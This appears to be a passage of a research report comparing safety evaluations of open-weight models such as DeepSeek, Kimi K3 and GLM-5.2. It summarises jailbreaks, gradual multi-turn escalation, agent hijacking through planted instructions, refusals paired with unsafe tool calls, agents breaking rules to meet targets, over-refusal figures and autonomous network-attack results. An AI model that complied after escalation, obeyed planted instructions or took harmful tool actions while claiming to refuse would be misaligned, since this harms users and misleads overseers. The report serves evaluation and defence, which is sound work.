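Some replies in Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Swahili began with a warning and then gave partial harmful instructions. In French, Korean, Japanese and Farsi, the models tended to avoid direct refusals, which may be impolite in those cultures. A judge model set up to detect English-style refusals could misclassify both kinds of reply. The institutes concluded that judge models still need human oversight and that literal translations of prompts aren't good enough.

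### Long conversations

A chat model bases each reply on the whole conversation. A user can start with something harmless and move towards a harmful goal in small steps, none of which looks much worse than the one before. The model's partial answers also become part of the conversation, which may make it more likely to comply again than to refuse.

Longer conversations give a model more chances to fail, even if its behaviour stays the same throughout. Testers must compare the model's replies at different points in the conversation to find out whether its behaviour changes.

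Salmani and Lewis (2026) tested three open-weight models in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*. Each conversation began with one of two harmful requests, for specialised medical advice or for information about building a weapon. A second copy of the model played a persistent user, and the classifier Llama Guard 4 labelled each reply safe or unsafe. The table shows the share of replies it labelled safe.

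| Model | Request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | Medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| gpt-oss-20b | Weapon | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Weapon | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma 4 26B | Weapon | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The 51st-reply figures come from 2,500 conversations for each model and request, so they are fairly precise for these two requests but provide little evidence about fraud or self-harm. The study used only one classifier, which may have labeled more of the later replies unsafe because of the hostile context. Different judges might give quite different rates, though the decline is large and appears in every row.

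The simulated user's messages generally became milder as the conversation went on, while the model's replies became less safe. This suggests that the replies depend on the earlier conversation as well as the latest message. But a mild message can refer back to a harmful goal, so Salmani and Lewis don't claim to have isolated the cause.

*SafeMT* (2025), a test of models that accept images as well as text, found that harmful answers increased with the number of turns. Gemma 3 had the largest increase between a single prompt and a two-turn conversation.

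In the study by Ma and colleagues, adaptive multi-turn attacks worked consistently, while fixed jailbreak templates had limited success overall. Qwen3-VL gave safe answers 89% of the time on average across four fixed benchmarks (excluding BBQ, which tests for bias), but only 33% of its replies were safe under 30 kinds of jailbreak, some of them multi-turn. Each of the 100 harmful requests drew an unsafe reply under at least one of these jailbreaks.

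### When the model can act

An AI agent can do harm through its tool calls, which are structured instructions for other software to do something, such as send an email or place a trade. The software may carry out a harmful call even if the accompanying text is a refusal. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) found refusals accompanied by harmful tool calls in all six models they tested. There were 219 such cases even when the models' instructions emphasised safety.

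Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, measured how often refusals in chat fail to carry over to tool use. They gave five open-weight models matched requests in finance, healthcare, education and law, with and without tools. Fixed rules flagged unsafe calls, such as one that requested protected patient data or skipped a required approval. Their main measure was:

divergence = requests refused in chat that led to an unsafe tool call ÷ requests refused in chat

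| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Divergence with tools |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3 14B | 75% | 52% |
| Mistral 7B | 44% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 76% | 23% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63% | 13% |
| Command R 7B | 67% | 10% |

Qwen refused about 289 of the 384 harmful requests in chat, then made unsafe tool calls for about 150 of those 289. Command R called a tool for only 11% of harmful requests, but this low figure is less reassuring because every one of those calls was unsafe and the model also used tools for only 40% of harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

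The tool versions of the prompts named particular tools, so some of the difference may come from wording. Safety reminders in the model's instructions reduced Gemma's divergence from 25% to 3%, but Qwen's only from 63% to 39%. Published results for tool use should therefore state which instructions the testers used.

Gupta and colleagues also looked for an internal signal associated with refusal, using a method similar to the language study's. In four of the five models, the signal was weaker when tools were available. Restoring it prevented some unsafe calls, mostly by stopping the model from using tools at all, so it isn't yet a practical fix.

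### What 40 agent benchmarks leave out

*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) reviews 40 core benchmarks published between April 2023 and March 2026. Thirty-four use a sandbox, an isolated environment where the agent's actions can't affect the outside world. Four run real tools inside isolated containers, one uses live websites, and one has a language model imitate the tools.

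Sandboxes are sensible because a test of harmful actions shouldn't cause real harm. But an agent may look safe in a simple environment only because it has few ways to do damage. The review argues that more realistic tests find more unsafe behaviour, but its evidence is weak because the benchmarks it compares also use different tasks and models.

The review also identifies several other gaps:

- 26 benchmarks give the agent only a limited set of tools.
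- 24 measure safety without measuring whether the agent is still useful, and only one explicitly tests over-refusal.
- None focuses on whether an agent behaves consistently when testers reword a task.
- None tests whether an agent loses a safety instruction, such as "confirm before acting", when it summarises a long history to save space.
- None systematically compares languages and cultures, or measures how safety changes over extended use.

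Li and colleagues also ran 12 models on four of the benchmarks. The table shows results for five of the open-weight models, and higher figures mean less safe behaviour. AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks for its user. AgentDojo and InjecAgent test agent hijacking, in which instructions hidden in material the agent reads make it act against its user. ODCV-Bench tests whether the agent breaks rules to meet a performance target. The next section covers hijacking results for DeepSeek and GLM-5.2.

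| Model | AgentHarm | AgentDojo | InjecAgent | ODCV-Bench |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| gpt-oss-20b | 0.06 | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.33 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| GLM-5.1 | 0.12 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.20 | 0.97 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | No result | 0.92 | 0.42 | 0.16 |

The four benchmarks ranked the models' safety differently. Kendall's W, which is 1 when rankings match perfectly, was 0.10, whereas four random rankings would average 0.25. Some disagreement is natural because the benchmarks measure different risks, and InjecAgent barely separates the models, since ten of the 12 scored zero. But AgentDojo and InjecAgent both test hijacking, and Kimi K2.5 looks almost defenceless on one and perfectly safe on the other. A single "agent safety" score would therefore mean little without the name of the test.

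### One request in three settings

A user might ask gpt-oss-20b to write a text message telling a customer that their parcel needs a £2 redelivery fee. A courier company could have a good reason to ask, but fake delivery fees are a common scam.

If the user asks once in English, the nearest published result is OpenAI's score for "illicit/non-violent" requests. The next table covers the same request in other languages, in long conversations and with tool use.

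| Setting | How the request changes | Nearest result for gpt-oss-20b | Main limitation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English, single question | No change | 98.3% of answers not unsafe | Unknown share of fraud prompts |
| Another language | The user asks in Hindi | 0.4% of translated harmful prompts answered unsafely, 31.8% of harmless ones refused | Averages over 60 languages and many harms |
| Long conversation | The user gradually turns the message into an imitation of a real company's | 65.6% of answers not unsafe | The prompts are also harder in other ways |
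| Tool use | The user asks the model to send the message to 500 phone numbers | 0.06 out of 1 on AgentHarm | 50 tasks covering 11 kinds of harm |

The long-conversation figure comes from OpenAI's harder set of prompts for the same category. Salmani and Lewis's rates are for much longer conversations but cover only medical advice and weapons. For the Hindi request, the refusal rate on harmless prompts matters as much as the attack success rate, because the user may really work for a courier.

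A scammer could also have a long conversation in Hindi with a model that can send messages. None of these scores covers that combination. The earlier calculation gave 18,840 combinations of harm, language and setting, so developers will have to choose which to test.

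## What independent testers found in DeepSeek, Kimi and GLM models

Two government bodies have published some of the most detailed outside tests of Chinese open-weight models. They are CAISI, the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, and its British counterpart, the AI Security Institute (AISI). Nonprofits, security companies and individual researchers have tested many of the same models.

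### DeepSeek's models of 2025

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published an evaluation of three DeepSeek models: R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1. It compared them with three hosted US models (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and Anthropic's Opus 4) and one open-weight US model (gpt-oss). Thirteen of the 19 benchmarks measured performance. The safety results covered agent hijacking, jailbreaks and political censorship.

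In a simulated environment, agents based on R1-0528, the most secure of the three DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times more likely than US frontier models to follow an attacker's planted instructions. Some hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware or passed on login details. CAISI's announcement doesn't give the underlying rates, so the size of the problem is hard to judge. For example, the R1-0528 agents could have followed the instructions 6% of the time compared with 0.5% for the US models, or 60% compared with 5%.

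When the testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's R1-0528 responded to 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the US models.

To measure censorship, the testers counted how often each model repeated inaccurate or misleading claims that the Chinese Communist Party promotes. DeepSeek's models did so four times as often as the US ones. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek V3.1 repeated such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, while the US models did so in 2% to 3%.

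The security news site iHLS reports that the test had 190 questions. If each model answered each question once, V3.1 repeated the party's claims about 10 times in English and 23 times in Chinese, compared with four to six times for a US model. The difference in English could be due to chance, but the difference in Chinese is too large for that. An English-only test would have missed most of the problem.

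DeepSeek's own safety evaluation of R1 came only with the later *Nature* paper.

CAISI has a political mandate. Under the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, it must evaluate Chinese frontier models and look for security weaknesses and foreign influence. The commerce secretary presented the DeepSeek results as proof that "American AI dominates". This mandate probably affects which models and subjects CAISI chooses more than it affects the scores. Other testers can check the results on the public benchmarks but not on the private ones.

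### DeepSeek V4 Pro

In May 2026 CAISI (2026) published an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro that covers only capability and cost. It has no results on refusals, jailbreaks, hijacking or censorship.

Of its nine benchmarks, the one on cybersecurity has the most to do with harm. It draws on 285 difficult capture-the-flag challenges. V4 Pro solved an estimated 32% of them, Opus 4.6 solved 46% and GPT-5.5 solved 71%. V4 Pro's figure is an estimate because the testers ran only some of the challenges and inferred the rest using a method from exam statistics. The method gives each model a capability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, then assumes that:

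probability of success = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*θ* − *δ*))

CAISI reports overall capability in points, and each additional 200 points triples a model's odds of solving a task. V4 Pro has 800 points and GPT-5.5 has 1,260, so on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

By this measure V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, which was eight months old. DeepSeek's own results had suggested a gap of only two months.

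FAR.AI, the organisation behind the safety gap study, tested V4 Pro's safeguards ten days later. *Security Stress Test* (Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine, 2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past them in 98% to 100% of attempts in every domain tested: CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and terrorism. A public jailbreak written for the previous DeepSeek model still worked unchanged. The success rates are too close to 100% to show which of these domains DeepSeek protects worst.

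CAISI did test DeepSeek V4's safeguards two months later, when it needed comparison models for its report on GLM-5.2.

### What CAISI found in GLM-5.2

Z.AI released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026, and CAISI published *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) on 8 July. Under each heading, the assessment records what Z.AI had reported on that subject. It states that Z.AI had reported no benchmark results for cyber capability, agent security or safeguards.

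The testers downloaded the weights and ran the models on their own servers, with no added filters. They left the models' trained refusals in place. The table shows the safeguard and security tests.

| Subject | Test | Result for GLM-5.2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious cyber requests | 30 single requests, alone and with public jailbreaks | Refused most of them |
| Exploit development | 10 tasks of up to 300 messages each | Never refused |
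| Sensitive biology | A private set of questions | Answered more than US models did, and fewer than other Chinese models did |
| Hijacking with public attacks | The best of 31 known attacks, for four malicious tasks and three kinds of document or message | Never hijacked |
| Hijacking with tailored attacks | An automated search for attacks on each model, for one malicious task | Held out longer than other open-weight models, but not as long as hosted US ones |

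Public jailbreaks had little effect on GLM-5.2. For each model, the testers picked the most effective of 30 jailbreaks and checked how much relevant detail the answers contained. In the cyber tests, the best jailbreak tended to make GLM-5.2's answers less detailed. StrongREJECT's score is designed to detect such "empty" jailbreaks.

The exploit tasks come from ExploitBench, a public benchmark built on recent flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. With only ten tasks, the true refusal rate could be as high as 26%. But the model could have stopped at any point in each task, so the result is stronger evidence than answers to ten short questions.

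The biology benchmark measures whether a model answers and in how much detail, but not whether the answer is correct. A confident, detailed and wrong answer counts against a model as much as a correct one. The result therefore reflects GLM-5.2's willingness to discuss sensitive biology and gives little indication of how useful the model would be to someone with bad intentions.

CAISI tested the US models with their companies' filters switched on, as the public uses them, and GLM-5.2 without any filters, as a self-hosting user would run it. The results are a fair comparison of what users can obtain from each model, but not of how well the developers trained their models to refuse, because a filter may have blocked some questions that a US model would have answered.

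GLM-5.2's hijacking results are better than its predecessor's record suggests. In the review by Li and colleagues, GLM-5.1 did very badly on AgentDojo but got a perfect score on InjecAgent. Z.AI may have improved the model, or CAISI's private test may be more like InjecAgent. Developers can also train against public attacks, so GLM-5.2's perfect score against them is less impressive than it sounds. The tailored attacks are a better guide to what a real attacker could do, but that test covered only one malicious task and one way of delivering the attack.

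CAISI describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily someone could misuse the model, because it tested only prompts, not modified weights.

GLM-5.2 scored 21.4% on the full ExploitBench set of 41 flaws, compared with 40.7% for GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Claude Mythos Preview. CAISI judged GLM-5.2's overall cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6. *Assessing GLM-5.2 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*, by the security company Irregular, used different tests and put the model in a similar range to GPT-5.2, Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. GLM-5.2 often got through the early stages of a long simulated attack but never completed one.

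Z.AI's own ExploitBench score for GLM-5.2, which it published two months later with GLM-5.3, is only three points higher than CAISI's.

### Why SaferAI saw no refusals at all

According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks that SaferAI, an AI safety nonprofit, gave it in offensive cybersecurity and dual-use biology, meaning biology with both peaceful and harmful uses. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

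The wording of the requests probably explains most of the apparent conflict between this result and CAISI's finding that GLM-5.2 refused most malicious cyber requests. CAISI wrote its 30 requests to state a malicious or unauthorised purpose, because many cyber tasks are also ordinary security work. A model can refuse such a request based on the stated purpose alone, and stated purpose also made a large difference in Hadley's terrorism study. In an exploit task, the tester gives the model a flawed program and asks how far someone could exploit the flaw, which a company's own security team might also want to know. GLM-5.2 refused none of CAISI's exploit tasks either, so the two testers' findings may not conflict on this kind of work.

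The type of task could also matter. In an agentic task, the model repeatedly writes code, runs it and reacts to the result, and each step may look harmless on its own. GLM-5.2's results are consistent with the gap between chat and tool use that Gupta and colleagues measured, but CAISI's exploit tasks differed from its malicious requests in both wording and format. To separate the effects of wording and format, a tester would need to give the model agentic tasks with an openly malicious purpose and single questions without one.

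Hosting is a poor explanation for the difference between the two testers' results. CAISI ran the weights without added filters, so the refusals it saw came from the model itself, and anyone else running the model should see them too. Hosting does help explain the contrast with Claude, because Anthropic can add filters to it. CAISI also warns that GLM-5.2 might behave differently through Z.AI's service, which it did not test.

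The biology results differ slightly more. GLM-5.2 complied with CAISI's questions less often than the other Chinese models, so it must have declined or only partly answered some of them. SaferAI's dual-use tasks may have looked more like normal laboratory work than CAISI's questions did.

*An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) reports similar results. It grades nine developers on the risks in the EU's Code of Practice, and its benchmarks include two for CBRN weapons. HarmBench contains direct requests for help with chemical or biological harm. SOSBench contains requests for help specific enough to be useful in practice, and a model fails if its answer goes beyond general knowledge. Z.AI scored 95.3 out of 100 on HarmBench but got a D on SOSBench. DeepSeek scored 50.5 and got an F. Some developers outside China also did much better on HarmBench than on SOSBench.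 Six of the nine developers scored above 85 on HarmBench, but only Anthropic and OpenAI got better than a D+ on SOSBench.

A model that never refuses security work can also help defenders. Axios reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate a breach involving OpenAI's models, after safeguards on US frontier models had stopped those models from helping. SaferAI's Henry Papadatos, quoted by The Next Web, argues, however, that attackers adapt faster than defenders, since a hospital can't change its methods in a week the way a ransomware group can.

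### Kimi K3 before its weights were public

CAISI had evaluated an earlier Moonshot model, Kimi K2 Thinking, after its release in November 2025. CAISI found it only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 in cybersecurity, software, science and mathematics.

Moonshot introduced Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to release the weights by 27 July. On 23 July, UK AISI and CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment of the model's cyber capabilities. They ran only some of their usual cyber tests because of how the model was hosted, and they call the results preliminary.

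On ExploitBench, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. K3 never reached the most serious outcome, in which an attacker can run any code on the target. The most capable models reached it on an average of 20 of the 41 tasks.

The institutes also had K3 attack a simulated company network of about 20 machines, starting from a point inside it. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. K3 reached step 17 on average. GLM-5.2 reached step 11, and the strongest US models averaged 28.5 steps.

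K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. Ten attempts are too few to estimate a success rate, which could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. The network was also easier than a real one because it had no active defenders or defensive tools, the model was not penalized for setting off alerts, and the designers had ensured that a route through it existed. Even so, the institutes conclude that K3 can attack small, poorly defended company systems on its own when someone directs it to and gives it initial access.

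The assessment briefly reports that safeguards did not prevent K3 from attempting exploit development or attacks during the tests. It gives no refusal rate and no results on biology, hijacking or any other harm. Unlike the GLM-5.2 report, it also doesn't list what the developer had published on the subject.

The institutes published their results four days before Moonshot's deadline, when the company could still have changed its plans. Moonshot then released the weights under a custom licence, according to TechInformed's *Open weight AI model Kimi K3 completes simulated network attack*.

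### The versions that followed

AISI also tested GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026, using short cyber tasks at four difficulty levels and longer attacks on simulated networks. In July it estimated that the best open-weight models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

The next models from both Moonshot and Z.AI came with more information about cyber risk. Z.AI said nothing about cyber risk when it released GLM-5.2, but two months later, in August, it published cyber scores with GLM-5.3. Fasano and colleagues note that CAISI assessed GLM-5.3 in September and called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight model".

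AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) reports that Moonshot announced in October that it had reduced the offensive cyber capabilities of Kimi K3.1 Pro. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in December, compares the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger security measures. K3.1 Pro still did about as well as Mythos 5, a closed Anthropic model from June, and became the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

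Moonshot's statement and AISI's can both be true, since a developer can reduce an ability and still leave much of it. Moonshot is comparing K3.1 Pro with what it would have been without the changes, a comparison only Moonshot can make. AISI measured the ability that remained, which is what matters to anyone defending a network.

### Outside tests of other harms

A few outside tests go beyond weapons and security. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) gives results by category for 11 open-weight models. The table shows the percentage of prompts that each of five of these models failed.

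| Category | Kimi K2.6 | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | gpt-oss-120b | Llama 3.3 70B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hate speech and incitement | 13.2 | 16.8 | 17.6 | 5.8 | 36.8 |
| Explicit sexual content | 23.4 | 24.4 | 29.2 | 18.1 | 53.8 |
| Self-harm | 13.6 | 13.1 | 14.3 | 6.6 | 26.2 |

The three Chinese models did better than Llama, which is much older, and worse than gpt-oss in all three categories. Most of the 11 models' scores on the self-harm test are exact multiples of 1/61, so the test probably has only about 60 prompts. With so few prompts, a failure rate of 13% has a margin of error of eight or nine points, and the differences between the Chinese models are not meaningful.

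*Kimi K3 Safety Audit* (Agarwal, 2026) covers misalignment, honesty, persuasion, unnecessary refusals, jailbreaks and dual-use knowledge. It ran Kimi K3 on Moonshot's own service, with the model's reasoning step and the company's filter switched on, and ran the official weights on another company's servers, with neither. This is a sensible way to see how much the model's behaviour depends on its surroundings, but it can't isolate the filter's effect, because the reasoning step and the host also changed and either could affect the answers. A third run with only the filter switched off would isolate that effect.

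Chinese institutions also test these models. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* describes the work of CAICT, a government research institute that tests models with an industry alliance. Its July 2025 round covered 15 models from three companies, including two from DeepSeek, and its tests have found high risks in some Chinese models. But most of its published results are anonymous, so while they may help the companies involved, they don't help someone deciding whether to use a DeepSeek model.

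### Which harm domains outsiders have covered

The next table shows which of the three model families have outside results in each harm domain. The middle column covers the tests by CAISI, AISI, SaferAI, FAR.AI and Irregular described above. The last column covers work by researchers and competing companies, including Reflection's refusal tests and the travel-agent study. "None" means only that these evaluations contain no result.

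| Harm domain | Government institutes and specialist testers | Researchers and competitors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cyberattacks | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | GLM |
| Biological and chemical weapons | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM (mostly biology) | DeepSeek, GLM |
| Agent hijacking | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM | Kimi, GLM |
| Terrorism | DeepSeek | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM (combined with other violence) |
| State censorship | DeepSeek | None |
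| Hate speech | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Sexual content | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Suicide and self-harm | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Fraud | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Persuasion and manipulation | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Deception and loss of control | None | DeepSeek, Kimi, GLM |
| Harm to animals | None | DeepSeek, GLM |
| Emotional dependence | None | None |

The best-equipped testers concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and security, as do the most detailed tests by OpenAI and Z.AI. CAISI focuses on these subjects because its brief is national security, which is also why it tested DeepSeek for censorship. The focus is also practical, because a program can check whether an exploit works or whether an agent sent the wrong email, but not whether a reply helped a suicidal teenager.

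Some concentration on severe risks makes sense because specialist skills and government access are most useful there. But it leaves small studies and Reflection, which sells a competing model, to cover the harms that ordinary users are most likely to encounter. CAISI's GLM-5.2 report omits the censorship test from its DeepSeek evaluation.

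## Why developer-run and independent evaluations differ

CAISI and SaferAI, which are both independent of GLM-5.2's developer, got different results from the model largely because they gave it different tasks. Results can differ for more reasons when one of the testers is the developer, which decides which results to publish, knows what went into the training data and gains from a good score. Outside testers know less about the training data and have interests of their own.

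*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) calls an evaluation independent if the testers can use their own judgement and publish without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies their computers and funding. They must also be able to run and repeat the tests, and to keep doing so over time. METR's review of gpt-oss doesn't meet this definition, because METR didn't run the tests and needed OpenAI's approval to publish.

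### Choosing the tests and the results

A developer can run 20 benchmarks and publish only the 12 best scores. Every published score would be correct, but readers would still get too good an impression of the model.

DeepSeek V4 Pro looked much closer to the best US models on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose than on CAISI's. CAISI had committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't pick them to fit the results. However, its chart of the comparison leaves out the CAISI benchmarks on which V4 doesn't lag. The full results are more balanced. For example, V4 scored 97% on a set of mathematics competition problems, ahead of Opus 4.6 at 92%.

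DeepSeek's claims about V4 were also more modest than its choice of benchmarks suggests. The company reported in its technical paper that V4 trails the best models by about three to six months, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*.

*The Benchmark Trap* (2026) describes a worse case. Yann LeCun, Meta's former chief AI scientist, said in an interview that the Llama 4 results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team used different models for different benchmarks. Anyone who downloaded one of those models would not have got all the published scores.

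Such cases may be uncommon. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) compares benchmarks on which leading developers have published scores with benchmarks on which they haven't. If developers trained towards the published ones or hid their bad results, models should look more capable on those benchmarks than on the rest. The difference was not statistically significant. But the comparison covered capability benchmarks. A bad safety score is easier to leave out, because many developers publish so few that nobody would notice one missing.

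### Training towards known benchmarks

Anyone can download HarmBench, so its prompts can end up in a model's training data by design or by accident. The model may then refuse those prompts but comply with similar ones.

Outsiders may know little about a developer's links to a benchmark. OpenAI funded the creation of FrontierMath, a difficult mathematics benchmark, and kept this secret until it released its o3 model. *The Benchmark Trap* adds that OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the questions. None of this shows that OpenAI broke the promise.

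*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested safety filters on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B judged 91.0% of the public prompts correctly but only 33.8% of the new ones. The researchers suspect that it had learned the public prompts too closely. But the new prompts were also harder, because they hid the harmful purpose in the context. These results are for filters, so they may not apply to chat models.

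The HarmBench results from Neuwinger and colleagues are some evidence against memorisation. If models had memorised the prompts, rewording them should produce more harmful answers. For six of the seven models, the overall attack success rate was lower on the reworded prompts. But the prompts they reworded were already translations, which the models are unlikely to have seen. In matched pairs of prompts, rewording helped the attacker more often than not for four of the models. Rewording also raised the overall success rate on a separate set of prompts from WildGuard.

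Training towards a benchmark can make a model safer, even if the developer only wanted a better score. For example, a model that learns to refuse more kinds of scam request is safer against those scams. But the score becomes misleading when readers treat it as evidence about how the model handles other kinds of request.

### Fixed prompts and persistent attackers

A fixed benchmark often gives the model one chance to fail on each prompt, while an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is:

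1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

If attempts were independent, a model that fails on 1% of single attempts would fail at least once in 200 attempts about 87% of the time. Gray Swan's program made up to 200 attempts at each scenario when it attacked Beam. A developer measuring single attempts and an outsider allowing 200 could therefore correctly report failure rates of 1% and 87% for the same model and request. Real attempts aren't independent, since a good attacker learns from each one and some requests may never succeed.

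*EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) surveyed 373 studies and found no broad safety protocol that testers apply consistently to leading models. Organisations differ in the attacks they consider, the number of attempts they allow and the judge models they use.

Developers don't always use the easier method. Reflection itself commissioned the attacks on Beam, while the outside terrorism test that Hadley described used single questions with no follow-up. A developer could argue that hardly any user would try 200 times, but that argument is stronger for a hosted model, which the company can monitor, than for a downloaded one.

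### Time and money

Outsiders who test a model before release often have little time. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that the testing organisations UK AISI and Apollo Research had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can barely correct mistakes or repeat a surprising result, so they may miss a dangerous ability or overestimate one. Longer access takes up the developer's staff time and can delay the release, so companies have a reason to limit it.

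Independent evaluators can test an open-weight model for as long as they like after release, but by then attackers have the weights too. These evaluators also rarely have the budget for work like OpenAI's retraining of gpt-oss.

### Filters, refusals and training data

A developer may test its hosted service with filters on, while an outsider tests the weights without them. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, criticises companies that publish only results with safeguards in place, because the model then looks less dangerous than it would be after a successful jailbreak. Such results are still the right ones for customers of the hosted service, but not for people who run their own copy.

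Only the developer can supply a version of a hosted model that doesn't refuse, but outsiders can make their own from open weights, as FAR.AI did. A developer may still remove refusals more effectively, because it has its own training methods and knows how it taught the model to refuse.

A developer can search a model's training data for benchmark prompts or hazardous documents. Publishing the weights doesn't reveal that data, so an outsider can usually only guess at its contents from the model's answers. Charnock and colleagues argue that sharing such information would help outsiders find blind spots and check a company's claims, though competitors could learn from it if it leaked.

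### Freedom to publish

Outside evaluators who get early access to a model usually have to sign a contract. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) write in *Frontier AI Auditing* that the public rarely sees the terms, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of these evaluations.

The developer can also decide whether to invite outside testers. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gives OpenAI's safety framework 25% for replication by third parties because the company promises outside tests only if it considers them necessary.

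Adan and colleagues cite an argument that outside researchers who depend on a company's computers or free credits may avoid findings that could end their access, even if nobody asks them to.

Some restrictions are reasonable. A tester shouldn't publish instructions for a weapon, and a developer should have a chance to correct factual errors, but it shouldn't be able to veto the conclusions.

### What 186 release reports contain

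*Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, November 2025) compares what developers and outsiders report. It covers 186 reports that developers published with their models and 248 later sources, 211 of which contain only outside evaluations. The figures here come from a 2026 revision unless stated otherwise.

The researchers looked for seven subjects: bias, sensitive content such as hate speech, unequal performance for different groups, environmental costs, privacy, financial costs, and the working conditions of people who label data or moderate content. They scored the reporting on each subject from 0 to 3:

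- 0: no evaluation
- 1: a vague mention, such as "We check for X"
- 2: a result with little explanation of the method
- 3: enough detail to understand the result

Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. The real gap is probably smaller, because a developer's report scores zero on every subject it omits, while the average for outside evaluations seems to count only the subjects each source evaluated. The researchers also accepted outside papers only if they had passed peer review, which tends to require a clear account of the method. The scores measure how much detail a report contains, not how good the test was.

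Independent evaluators covered bias, harmful content and unequal performance more thoroughly than developers did, but they concentrated on popular models. In the first version of their study, which used fewer sources, Reuel and colleagues counted 205 independent evaluations of sensitive content for Meta's models and 19 for Z.AI's.

Developers' reporting became less detailed over time, most clearly on environmental costs. The table gives average scores for models released in three quarters.

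| Subject | July–September 2022 (4 models) | April–June 2025 (22 models) | July–September 2025 (11 models) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Bias | 1.50 | 0.32 | 1.09 |
| Sensitive content | 1.50 | 0.55 | 1.36 |
| Environmental costs | 2.25 | 0.27 | 0.18 |
| All seven subjects | 1.25 | 0.28 | 0.66 |

Scores for bias and sensitive content recovered in the last quarter, but with so few models, a quarterly average depends heavily on which companies released one. Comparing one company's models over time avoids this problem. Meta scored 3 on bias for OPT, Llama 1 and Llama 2, but 1 for Llama 4. It scored 3 on environmental costs for both Llama 2 and Llama 4, so not every developer cut back on the same subjects.

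The researchers also interviewed ten people who work for model developers. One said that, given the political climate, bias is "something we downplay". Another said companies leave out environmental results to avoid looking bad. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their explanations fit the scores.

Outsiders can't fill every gap, because only the developer can say with authority where the training data came from, what the training cost, which hardware it used, and who labelled the data and under what conditions. About 8% of developers' reports mentioned the labelling work, and outsiders reported almost nothing about it. Even developers sometimes lack the facts. One interviewee said that some computing providers won't disclose where their data centres are, which makes emissions hard to estimate.

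The study leaves out weapons and cyberattacks, which developers can test more thoroughly than independent evaluators. Hardly any outside test of an open-weight model is as detailed as OpenAI's testing of gpt-oss.

### What open weights change

Developers are usually the only ones who can test a model properly before release and fix what they find. This matters more for an open-weight model, because developers can't fix copies that people have already downloaded. Developers don't always use this opportunity. For example, a public jailbreak for the previous DeepSeek model still worked on V4 Pro.

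Outsiders don't need permission to test open weights, and no company can cut off their access if it dislikes the results. They can also check their setup by reproducing the developer's published scores. CAISI ran DeepSeek's V4 Pro on rented processors with the company's recommended settings and first reproduced its published score on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. A faulty setup is therefore unlikely to explain V4 Pro's lower scores on CAISI's other tests.

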